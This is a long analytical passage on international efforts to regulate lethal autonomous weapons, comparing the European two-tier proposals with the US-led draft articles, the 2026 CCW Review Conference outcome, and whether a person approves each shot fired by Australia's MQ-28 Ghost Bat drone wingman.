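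French sources support them on the first point. A heading in the July 2020 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes fully autonomous lethal weapons as of no operational interest to the forces. Another, "Ni Rambo, ni Terminator" ("Neither Rambo nor Terminator"), states that every lethal weapon must fit into a chain of command. According to the report, lethal weapons with more autonomy would appear soon, but they fall outside the category that France renounces. Some experts cited by the ethics committee even regard a machine that modifies its own programming as a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so.

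The word "completely" causes much of the trouble, because a person activates and sends out every weapon, so arguably none is completely autonomous. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reports that several states wanted to close this gap, arguing that nominal human input is not enough if it does not materially affect how a weapon selects or attacks its targets. A ban with that wording would cover aircraft that companies could build today, such as a wingman ordered to attack anything hostile over half a continent.

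A different complaint about the other prohibitions is that they ban only what is already illegal. In May 2023, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Article 36 called this a "circular formulation".

In 2022, the sponsors of the two-tier proposal described weapons that cannot comply with the law as already "de facto prohibited", and wanted states to do more to put this prohibition into effect domestically. In their view, the first tier sets a legal minimum and the second has most of the practical effect.

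A ban on fully autonomous weapons has some value even if none of the states proposing it plans to break it. The French ethics committee thought that terrorist groups or some states might seek such weapons whatever the danger to civilians or their own troops. A treaty would not restrain terrorists, but it would commit the states that joined, including under later governments with fewer scruples. The ban drafted in 2022 covers developing, producing, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons, but does not mention exporting them, which the French committee also wanted to rule out.

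The prohibition based on effects is more useful than its critics suggest. Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on earlier arms control talks to argue that a prohibition need not rest on a clearly defined class of weapon. A rule against weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and control could keep an air force from fielding a wingman it wanted, if the aircraft's target recognition was poor enough. The rule is weakened, however, because the air force's own government would judge the test results.

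The reply therefore depends on the second tier. Bruun also argues that restrictions can clarify what humanitarian law requires, and this is the proposal's best feature. No treaty on the law of armed conflict expressly requires a commander to limit how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, or over what area. The second tier would require such limits, and an air force that currently relies on a general promise of human control would have to write them down.

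But the sponsors weakened this tier in revision. In 2022 states were to commit to using weapons with autonomous functions only if they met the conditions. The 2024 text "calls on" states to take the necessary measures, while keeping the firmer word "prohibit" for the first tier. States would share their practices voluntarily, and the technical committee that France still proposes would study new technology but not inspect weapons. The limits on time and area may vary with the situation, and the text sets no maximum for either. A state could therefore extend the ten minutes in case B to ten hours if its own lawyers judged that the situation allowed it.

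## The joint proposals of the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada

The two-tier papers would limit the time and area of every mission, but Britain, Australia and Japan have joined the United States, South Korea and Canada in proposals that treat such limits as only one of several measures for states to consider. The six governments argue that existing humanitarian law already prohibits any weapon that nobody could use lawfully and regulates the use of all others. They therefore see no need for a separate standard of human control.

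### From principles to draft articles

The six governments' first joint paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (Australia et al., 2022), is largely a compilation. They took many of its sentences from reports that the Group of Governmental Experts had already adopted by consensus, and noted where each came from. Japan (2022) told the Group that March that the aim was to "crystallise" what states had agreed in eight years of talks.

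The sponsors also said they mainly had in mind weapons whose operators rely on software to select and attack targets with lethal force, and have not identified a specific target before switching the weapon on. That description covers case B, the ten-minute authorization, but not case A, where a person has approved one identified aircraft. The paper ends with a mild commitment, under which states "intend to" apply the principles in their national systems "as appropriate".

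In March 2023 the same six governments turned this material into seven articles, published as *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland joined for a second revision that year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The sponsors submitted the draft again in 2024, joined by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and in 2025, joined by Czechia, according to lists kept by Reaching Critical Will. All six original governments were still sponsors in 2025, but UNODA's list of the Group's 2026 working papers includes nothing from them. The early revisions seem to have changed little, since the passages that American diplomats quoted from the second revision in 2024 differ from the March 2023 text by only a few words.

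### What the draft covers and prohibits

The draft applies to weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. Article 36 objected to the word "lethal" because death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. Because of that word, the draft might not cover a wingman that attacked only enemy drones.

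The three verbs could create another gap because they include identifying, whereas the American directive mentions only selecting and engaging. If software on a radar aircraft labels the hostile tracks and the wingman only chooses among them, a government could argue that the wingman identifies nothing and so falls outside the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, contains the same three verbs but describes the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That makes the argument harder to make, because the radar aircraft's software could count as part of the weapon.

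Article 1 starts from existing law, which forbids weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. The sponsors then apply this to design. Engineers must not design an autonomous weapon to do any of the following:

- target civilians or spread terror among them;
- carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm;
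- carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

A weapon that caused excessive harm in half its attacks would not do so "invariably". It would more likely fail a broader test in the same article, which allows states to develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects, as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of its use. To achieve this, states should test the weapon rigorously, conduct a legal review and consider building in precautions, such as limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and scale of operations. The sponsors also suggest self-deactivation and measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

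### What commanders must do

Article 2 is the closest the draft comes to a rule on human judgment. It requires anyone who relies on software to identify, select or engage a target to do so in good faith, with due diligence and in light of the information available. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the software is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The word "judgment" appears in none of the seven articles, only in an annex that includes the Group's earlier conclusion that human judgment is essential to lawful use.

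Urgency is a reasonable factor, because the law has always required only precautions that are feasible at the time. But people in a hurry are the most likely to trust a doubtful label, and Article 2 sets no minimum performance for the software they rely on.

Under Article 3, on distinction, commanders and operators must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough to direct force against them. The word "potential" matters most for case B, because it means a commander can authorize attacks without knowing of any particular aircraft.

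Under Article 4, a commander who expects excessive civilian harm must not authorize the weapon's use. The draft lists six kinds of information that may bear on this assessment. In case B, the commander would want to know how many airliners were likely to cross the area in ten minutes, how many enemy aircraft might be there and how well the software told them apart. The list also includes the danger to civilians from each engagement, such as from falling wreckage, and the military benefit of using the wingman.

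Article 5 requires commanders and planners to work out which precautions are feasible. They might change the time or place of the operation, warn civilians to stay away, monitor the weapon or choose a different munition. Under the article, commanders may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution, if it would endanger civilians less than the alternatives.

### Accountability and legal review

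Article 6 lists what a state should have in place before it deploys an autonomous weapon. It should train its forces in humanitarian law, have domestic laws that allow it to punish them, and keep the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. It should also have ways to report and investigate possible violations. Operators should get controls they can readily understand, guidance on proper use, training in the software's limits, and rules of engagement. For a wingman, the duty to provide understandable controls could support a demand that pilots see why the software labelled a track as hostile, but the sponsors do not specify this.

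The draft mentions legal reviews only briefly, as a measure during development, while the 2022 principles cover them in more detail. States must review a modification that significantly changes how they use an existing weapon. A good review considers the weapon's planned uses and limitations, and advises on practical measures that would help keep its use lawful. Lawyers reviewing a wingman could recommend that an approval to attack expire after 30 seconds. But each state decides how to conduct its reviews and whether to share its methods.

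Article 7 limits the effect of everything before it. The articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

### The argument from existing law

The United States defended this approach in full in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, arguing that humanitarian law imposes duties on people and states, not machines. The rule on distinction therefore binds the commander who sends a wingman rather than the aircraft. For the same reason, the Pentagon's law of war manual does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if its software can make factual ones. On this view, a separate standard of control adds little if the commander has taken feasible precautions and has good grounds to expect that the wingman will attack only lawful targets.

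The American submission also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, pressing the button by reflex whenever the software recommends a strike. Software can take control away from a person and still carry out that person's intentions. The submission's example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

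Israel's use of Lavender showed that the reflexive operator is a strong example. The collision system is a weaker one, because every pilot wants to miss the ground and the software can safely assume that intention. A wingman in case B has to distinguish enemy aircraft from all others, and it cannot do that from its commander's intention alone.

The sponsors' main humanitarian argument is precision. The United States warns that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. It adds that states have used the Patriot, the Navy's Aegis air-defence system and missiles that lock on to a target after launch for decades without legal controversy. The warning deserves weight, but hitting a target accurately and choosing the right one are different abilities. A missile's accuracy against an aircraft that a person has chosen is not evidence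 that software would choose the right aircraft. The sponsors need test results on target selection, and good results on incoming missiles would not be enough, because the Patriot attacked allied jets in 2003.

The sponsors also value flexibility. The United States argues that the right level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon, and it prefers to define weapons by their use rather than by level of autonomy or type of software. In 2017 American diplomats compared the question to rocket engines, arguing that the law of war distinguishes between ways of using a rocket but not between solid and liquid fuel. A rule written this way should survive changes in technology, which matters for aircraft that may serve for decades.

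There is also a diplomatic case. The United States calls the Group uniquely suitable because all interested states can take part and it decides by consensus. It warns that work elsewhere could lead to conflicting rules. A treaty that the leading military powers refused to join would restrain few of the weapons that worry people, while a text that Washington helped to write at least keeps the United States involved. But the text has not attracted Washington's rivals. All 11 sponsors in 2025 were the United States or its treaty allies, and Russia had submitted papers of its own. Requiring consensus also makes agreement harder. The CCW's November 2026 conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding law, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

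### Whether the draft only restates the law

Critics of the Geneva talks complain that diplomats keep repeating what the law already requires. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, made this criticism of the report that the Group adopted in May 2023. After the same session, ICRC (2023) called for more specific and practical rules. Both were responding to the Group's work, not the draft articles. But Article 7 leaves the draft open to the same criticism, because the sponsors deny that the draft creates any obligation.

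In its reply, the United States accepts part of the criticism. It argues that reaffirming the law is not enough, so states should spell out how each rule applies to autonomous weapons and how to carry it out. The draft does this well in places. A military lawyer could turn the three factors in Article 2 and the six in Article 4 into a checklist for a squadron. Article 1 also addresses engineers, long before anyone uses the weapon.

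The sponsors mostly use "must" to restate duties that already bind their forces. They use "should" or "may" for most of the practical additions, such as testing, limits on area and understandable controls. The Cove calls Australia's position in the talks "permissive in form", citing the papers Australia has co-sponsored with Washington and London, and that is a fair description of the draft articles.

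ICRC (2026) raises a more difficult objection. It accepts the sponsors' premise that the law addresses people, but argues that the law's rules on attacks presuppose human judgment in a specific context. Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of a strike, so commanders have to assess in advance whether *every* strike it might make would be lawful. Article 4 sets a different test, based on the expected harm from using the weapon.

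The difference can be large. Suppose that in one of every thousand missions like case B, an airliner carrying 200 people strays into the area and the wingman shoots it down by mistake. The expected loss is 0.2 deaths per mission, which a commander might consider acceptable for an important target. Under the ICRC's test, the commander must also address the possible strike on the airliner, for instance by closing the area to civil traffic or keeping the wingman away. Pilots also make mistakes, as the sponsors could point out, but that is a reason to compare the wingman with pilots on this particular mistake, and the draft does not require that comparison.

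### Cases A and B under the draft articles

In case A, a person has identified and selected the target, so the wingman does not meet the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Article 2 might still apply, because it mentions reliance on software to identify, select *or* engage a target. If it does, a pilot who leaves the moment of launch to the wingman must have reason to trust it to keep following the right aircraft. The draft has no rule on how long the approval lasts or whether the pilot can withdraw it.

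The draft permits Case B, an autonomous attack, if the commander has done the necessary work. The commander could satisfy all the articles over a closed stretch of ocean, with well-tested software and no better way to stop an urgent attack. The same order would be much harder to defend under Articles 3 and 4 beside an air route.

The draft does not require the wingman to stop if an enemy jams its link. It lists monitoring only as a possible precaution and self-deactivation only as a possible design feature. The ten-minute limit is also optional, so a commander could authorize attacks all night if the assessments of reliability and civilian harm supported it.

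### How the two groups' wording compares

The United States says the draft articles follow the two-tier approach, because they separate weapons that are unlawful by nature from weapons that need regulation. The term "two-tier" therefore doesn't distinguish the two groups' proposals. Norway, a sponsor of the two-tier papers, also starts from the limits in existing law, but wants them worded for a legally binding instrument.

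The table compares the March 2023 draft with the paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden and the 2024 text that followed it.

| Subject | Draft articles | Two-tier papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons covered** | Those that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force | 2024: those that can identify, select, track and attack targets |
| **Effects** | People must be able to anticipate and control them as the law requires | 2024: a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control |
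| **Full autonomy** | No attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible | No weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command |
| **Human control** | No general standard | 2022: "appropriate human control" throughout the weapon's life |
| **Predictability** | "Adequate reliability" in the circumstances | 2022: sufficient assurance at all times that the weapon will act foreseeably |
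| **Time and area** | Limits are a measure to consider | Limits are part of each mission's framework |
| **Changes to the mission** | No rule | A person must approve any substantial change |
| **Legal review** | A measure that development should include | 2022: a condition for acquiring or modifying the weapon |
| **Accountability** | Reports, investigations and action against personnel | 2022: the same, plus an after-action review where feasible |
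| **Commitment** | No new legal obligation | 2022: states "should commit" to the ban and the conditions |

The 2024 two-tier text and the draft articles overlap word for word in places. Both provide for measures to "control, limit or otherwise affect" the types of targets and the duration and scale of operations. The United States and its partners had used that phrase in their 2022 principles. Either the European group borrowed it or both groups picked it up in the same talks. Either way, they could probably agree on a common list of precautions quite easily.

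The clauses on full autonomy look similar but would treat a wingman that could decide to leave its assigned area and chase another aircraft differently. The two-tier papers would ban it outright, while the draft articles would ban it only if its commanders and operators would not be responsible for the attack that followed. A government could avoid the draft articles' ban by making the officer who launched the wingman answerable for whatever it did, even if that officer had no way to foresee the chase.

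The GCAP partners also support different texts. Britain and Japan sponsor the draft articles, while Italy and all three FCAS partners support the two-tier approach. Italy could cite a text it sponsored if it asked for software in the shared fighter that required a pilot to approve every substantial change to a wingman's mission. Britain and Japan could accept or refuse that request without contradicting the draft articles.

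Some governments in one group have also worked with members of the other. In 2024 Germany joined Canada in sponsoring a paper on biased software, and in 2025 it sponsored another paper with Britain, Australia and Canada, according to Reaching Critical Will and UNODA.

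## Whether the limits should be binding law

The two groups' proposals had enough wording in common for the Group of Governmental Experts to adopt a shared text in September 2026. In November the CCW's 128 members gave the experts until 2028 to turn it into an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary rules. Australia hopes to have ten operational Ghost Bats by then, so armed wingmen may well enter service before states decide whether the limits will be binding.

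### What the experts agreed about human control

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE on LAWS, developed its text through successive drafts from 2024. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase seems to combine three national positions: "context-appropriate" is the British adjective, the United States prefers "judgement", and the two-tier group had asked for "control". Delegates had argued over its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

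The final text requires "control and human judgment". Days after its adoption, an Italian delegate said people exercise these "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. If indirect control is enough, a commander who sets the area and the ten minutes in case B can claim to have control.

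The experts kept several practical measures from the draft. States should limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operations, and be able to deactivate it where feasible. But delegates at the preparatory meeting listed clauses that had disappeared, and four of them would have mattered for a wingman:

- **Effects.** The draft prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects, as humanitarian law requires. This could have ruled out case B beside an air route.
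- **Changes to the mission.** A weapon was not to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, even by learning in flight. This would have kept a wingman from chasing an aircraft out of its assigned area.
- **Reviews after modification.** States were to review changes that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. A wingman's software could change that way many times during its service.
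- **Reliability, predictability and traceability.** These words were missing from the December draft, returned in the June 2026 version and disappeared again in September. Traceability would have supported a demand for records of why the software labelled a track as hostile.

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put the whole agreement in doubt that week. The United States said afterwards that the Group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified weapons. France listed the missing rules on modified weapons and mission parameters as unfinished business. Losing the rules on mission parameters must have been painful for France, because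 they came closest to its own limit on full autonomy. Germany also wanted more in the text, while Britain and Japan welcomed it without complaint.

The experts did agree on a definition, something the British government had refused to give the Lords. Their "working characterization" covers systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Before the Group adopted the text by consensus, in den Bosch interpreted it as applying to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of the Group's last day. Under this interpretation, the definition covers an attack on a class of targets within which the software chooses, but not an attack on a particular formation that people have picked out. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

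Case B is therefore covered, but case A is less certain. The definition excludes attacks in which people decide both the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A pilot who approves a target two seconds before launch has arguably decided both. If the wingman waits three minutes for a better shot, the pilot has decided only the target, and an aircraft capable of case B might count as an autonomous weapon even in case A.

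### Forty-two states and three votes

By then 42 states had already said they were ready to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil told the experts on their behalf that the draft was a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The 42, who submitted the statement as a joint paper that November, included Italy and the FCAS partners but not Britain, Japan or Australia. They did not insist that the instrument be binding, so a government could sign the statement without committing itself to a treaty.

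By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half the membership, but a single objection can block a CCW decision.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so supporters of regulation also took the matter there. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year | What states voted to do | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
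|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Hold consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Ask the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 | The same three, Israel and the United States |
| 2026 | Ask the CCW to move to negotiating an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | The same five |

None of the seven allies voted against any of these resolutions. The United States did not oppose the first but, after a change of president, opposed the other two. China abstained in 2026. These votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty, because a government could vote for all three resolutions and still want the result to be voluntary.

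### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting countries at the conference's midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

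As 日本時事新聞 reports from the conference papers, the proposals differed on timing as well as legal form.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
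| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument whose nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American plan would have run for five years, until the next review conference in 2031. The decision in the last row does not use the word "negotiate". It requires the experts to write, by consensus, a document that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

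This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the "elements" of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced by Ziegler, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The 2028 recommendation also requires consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol, and any supporter of a treaty can block a recommendation that the text be voluntary. If both are blocked, existing law will continue to apply.

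### Where the allies stood

In the September debate on the next mandate, none of the seven allies demanded a binding treaty. France went furthest, saying the experts could receive a mandate to negotiate a future instrument, but it was ready to accept less. It had circulated a paper setting out options with Germany, Belgium and Singapore. Germany wanted to deepen the work on "a meaningful instrument", and Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support. According to press reports in November, Britain, France and Germany were among the states willing to negotiate before settling the legal form.

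Italy saw the definition as something to refine "in the negotiation of a future instrument", which implies that it expected one. Spain was pleased that the text kept the two-tier structure. It wanted the best possible mandate within the CCW but did not specify what that was.

Japan wanted rules that could win consensus among all CCW members, including the major powers. It had been blunter in a 2024 submission to the UN, which called for effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, 日本時事新聞 notes. Australia did not speak in the September debate. In its last detailed position, also from 2024, it said states should first agree on how existing law applies, which is much closer to the American view than to the French.

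### The case for a treaty

Treaty supporters argue that national policies are too varied and too easy to change. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which fairly describes the seven allies' policies. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress, and Germany's latest coalition agreement omits a promise that the previous ones contained. A government can also leave a treaty, but it must do so openly and give notice.

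The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is also a precedent for acting early. The CCW's members adopted it before any army had used the weapons in battle, and 111 states had joined the protocol containing the ban by May 2026.

The Red Cross and the campaigners want more than a binding version of the September text. ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature". It also wants a ban on unpredictable weapons, a proposal that had broad support but was dropped during the September talks. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has made similar demands.

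The phrase "by nature" would matter in case B. A fighter is a military objective by nature, so the wingman could still attack one if states read the ban on targeting people as not covering the pilot. An airliner that an enemy has chartered to carry troops becomes a military objective only through its use, so under the ICRC's rule a person would have to select it rather than software.

Singapore raised the most serious objection in September, that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Even without those states, a treaty could still bind every air force in GCAP and FCAS. All seven allies joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although the United States and Russia joined neither. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A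 treaty limiting wingmen would face the same pressure when its members feared an attack, which is when the limits would matter most.

The mine and cluster munitions treaties also came from negotiations outside the CCW, after consensus there had failed. Some observers now want states to consider that route for autonomous weapons. South Korea and South Africa warned against it because they fear rival sets of rules, although South Africa does want a negotiating mandate. Panama pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. A majority could therefore start talks over other members' objections, but those members might still be able to block an agreement.

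### The case for a text without legal force

In its paper for the November conference, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about revision is a good one, because a treaty drafted in 2027 might set rules for data links or target recognition that no longer made sense by 2035, when the first GCAP fighters are due. The point about speed is weaker. Under Washington's own timetable, even a first version would not have been ready until the end of 2029. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force less than three years after it was adopted, so a protocol drafted in 2027 could also be law by about the end of 2029.

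A voluntary text would also influence the allies more than campaigners tend to acknowledge. Britain's JSP 936 is policy, not law, but it still determines who must approve an armed wingman. If the defence ministries copied an international text into such documents, it would reach engineers and squadrons quickly, though a ministry under pressure could remove it just as quickly.

Norway and Switzerland both want a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding rules and voluntary guidance. A combination would suit loyal wingmen well, because a treaty could require a time limit on every authorization, while guidance that experts update regularly could cover displays and testing.

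### The case for existing law alone

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that each state should decide how people control them. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Australia has also long based its arguments on existing law.

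This position has advantages. The basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind every state, including those that would never sign a protocol. A list of specific bans might also encourage governments to treat anything not on it as permitted.

It depends, however, on states agreeing about what existing law requires, and the September talks showed that they do not. Brazil regards the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit as part of existing law. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan put a similar test into their own draft articles in 2023, but three years later the Group still could not agree to include it. An officer deciding whether to authorize case B would get little help from law that is still in dispute.

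### What would change for a wingman already flying

If states relied on existing law alone, nothing would change for the Ghost Bat. Australia would continue to review its weapons under Article 36 and decide for itself which software updates need a new review. Commanders would still have to assess the danger to civilians before each authorization.

A voluntary text could take effect as soon as the Australian Department of Defence rewrote its policy. The easiest changes would be to orders. Rules of engagement could limit how long any authorization like the one in case B lasts, without changes to the aircraft. An officer who exceeded that limit would be disobeying orders but not necessarily breaking the law.

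A protocol would take longer but could lead to criminal penalties. The experts report in November 2028 at the earliest, states would then have to adopt the text, and a CCW protocol enters into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it. It would bind Australia only if Australia joined. Parliament could then make violations a crime, as it did for cluster munitions in 2012, and officers and officials could be prosecuted for conduct that had previously broken only a departmental policy.

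The extent of changes to the aircraft would depend on whether the protocol covered only the use of autonomous weapons or also their design. A duty to record target selection would probably require new software, and a duty to be able to deactivate the aircraft under jamming could require new radios or an automatic cut-off. States might get time to make such changes, since the CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines let them postpone some technical requirements for up to nine years.

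For the pilot or battle manager, the wording would matter at least as much as the legal form. The September text calls for appropriate limits on duration but gives no figure. Even if it became a binding protocol, Australia's own lawyers would still decide the length of case B. A voluntary code with a ten-minute maximum would rule out anything longer for as long as Australia followed it.

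## Whether a person approves each shot

None of the seven allies has published a rule that clearly requires a person to approve each shot from a wingman, and the text the UN experts adopted in September 2026 contains no such rule either. Practice could still be stricter than the published rules. In both known trials in which the Ghost Bat released weapons, a person approved the attack first. An earlier trial tested whether one person aboard another aircraft could direct two Ghost Bats at once, which would affect how much attention that person could give each approval.

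Almost all public information about these trials comes from Boeing and the Australian government, and both want to export the aircraft. They have been fairly open about who gave the orders, but much less open about what that person could see.

### The battle manager and custody of a drone

The E-7A Wedgetail is a Boeing 737 airliner with a long radar on its back and battle managers at consoles in its cabin. Their screens combine the radar's tracks with data from other aircraft. They decide which fighter should go after which target, warn crews about threats, keep friendly aircraft from firing at each other and send fighters to a tanker before they run short of fuel. They don't fly any aircraft themselves. The fighter pilot who gets their order usually has the last look at the target, and can check the fighter's own sensors and hold fire.

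A Ghost Bat has no pilot to take a last look at the target. If the battle manager both assigns the target and authorizes the attack, any doubt about the target has to come from someone at the console.

Boeing and the RAAF use the word "custodianship" for responsibility over a Ghost Bat in flight. On a typical mission, an operator on the ground oversees take-off and then hands the aircraft to the crew of an E-7A, an F-35A or a Super Hornet, who give it tasks, according to the Wikipedia article *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat*. Target data can come from an aircraft other than the custodian's, as in the missile shot, when a Super Hornet flying beside the Ghost Bat supplied the data and the custodian was aboard the E-7A.

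The public accounts don't explain whether approval of a target stays in force when control of the aircraft changes hands. Suppose a battle manager approves a target, then passes the Ghost Bat to a fighter pilot before it fires. If the approval stands, the pilot becomes responsible for an attack that someone else judged. If the handover cancels the approval, the pilot has to assess the target from the beginning, perhaps with only seconds left.

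### One operator and two Ghost Bats

Boeing (2025) announced in June that a single operator aboard an airborne E-7A had controlled two flying Ghost Bats and a third, simulated one on a mission against an airborne target. The two real aircraft acted as escorts, flying ahead of the E-7A to protect it. The trial took place at Woomera, a test range in South Australia (Australian Department of Defence, *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone*, 2025). Boeing Defence Australia, the Australian government's defence scientists and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the control software together.

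The operator could handle two aircraft because software flew them once the operator had sent them on their missions. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, made this point in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025), contrasting the Ghost Bat with a typical drone, which an operator pilots constantly.

Who found the target is harder to establish. Glen Ferguson, who directs the program at Boeing, told Arthur that the mission was to "find, fix, track, target". Those are the first four steps of what air forces call the kill chain; the last two are engage and assess. Ferguson did not say how the Ghost Bats and the E-7A divided those jobs.

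The target in the trial may not have been a real aircraft. Boeing mentioned only an airborne target, but The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) describes it as simulated, and Sandboxx's *Boeing makes a significant step toward fielding truly combat capable drone wingmen* describes it as digital. If they are right, engineers put the target into the system, and the trial is no evidence that a Ghost Bat's own sensors can pick out a distant aircraft.

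No Ghost Bat had fired a weapon at that point, so any attack in the trial was simulated. Boeing did not disclose which weapons it simulated or from what range. It also did not say whether the operator approved each shot, so the trial is weak evidence about weapons release. It is better evidence that one operator can task two aircraft from one console, at least when the operator faces nothing unexpected.

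### The missile shot and its four commands

The missile shot took place at Woomera on 8 December 2025. The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone that Boeing (2025) described as "fighter-class". The Ghost Bat, the E-7A and the Super Hornet took off from separate locations, and an operator aboard the E-7A took custody of the Ghost Bat in the air. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in formation, identified the Phoenix and tracked it. All three aircraft then shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, the E-7A operator authorized the attack, and the Ghost Bat destroyed the Phoenix with an AIM-120.

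Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the RAAF, described the same sequence the next day at the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). He said the Super Hornets passed the target to the E-7A, where the custodian gave the Ghost Bat "the command authorities" to deploy, engage and fire.

Two months later Boeing said that the Ghost Bat had needed only four major commands, which TWZ's *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales* lists:

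1. Take off.
2. Fly an orbit on a defensive patrol.
3. Leave the patrol and intercept the target.
4. Arm the weapon and release the missile once within firing parameters.

Software did everything else, including planning the route to the target. The list doesn't show who gave each command. Since the E-7A operator took over only after take-off, the first command presumably came from someone on the ground.

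The fourth command is very close to case A, because the E-7A operator authorized an attack on a particular target and the software picked the moment of launch. Boeing hasn't disclosed the two facts that would show how much control a person had over the shot: how many seconds passed between the command and the launch, and whether the operator could have withdrawn approval during that time.

The aircraft carried a single missile, so approving the target also meant approving the only possible shot. Block 3 may carry two AIM-120s. If the first one misses, the software could treat the target as still approved and fire again, or it could wait for a new authorization. Only the second design would require a person to approve each shot, and it isn't clear from the four commands which one Boeing has built.

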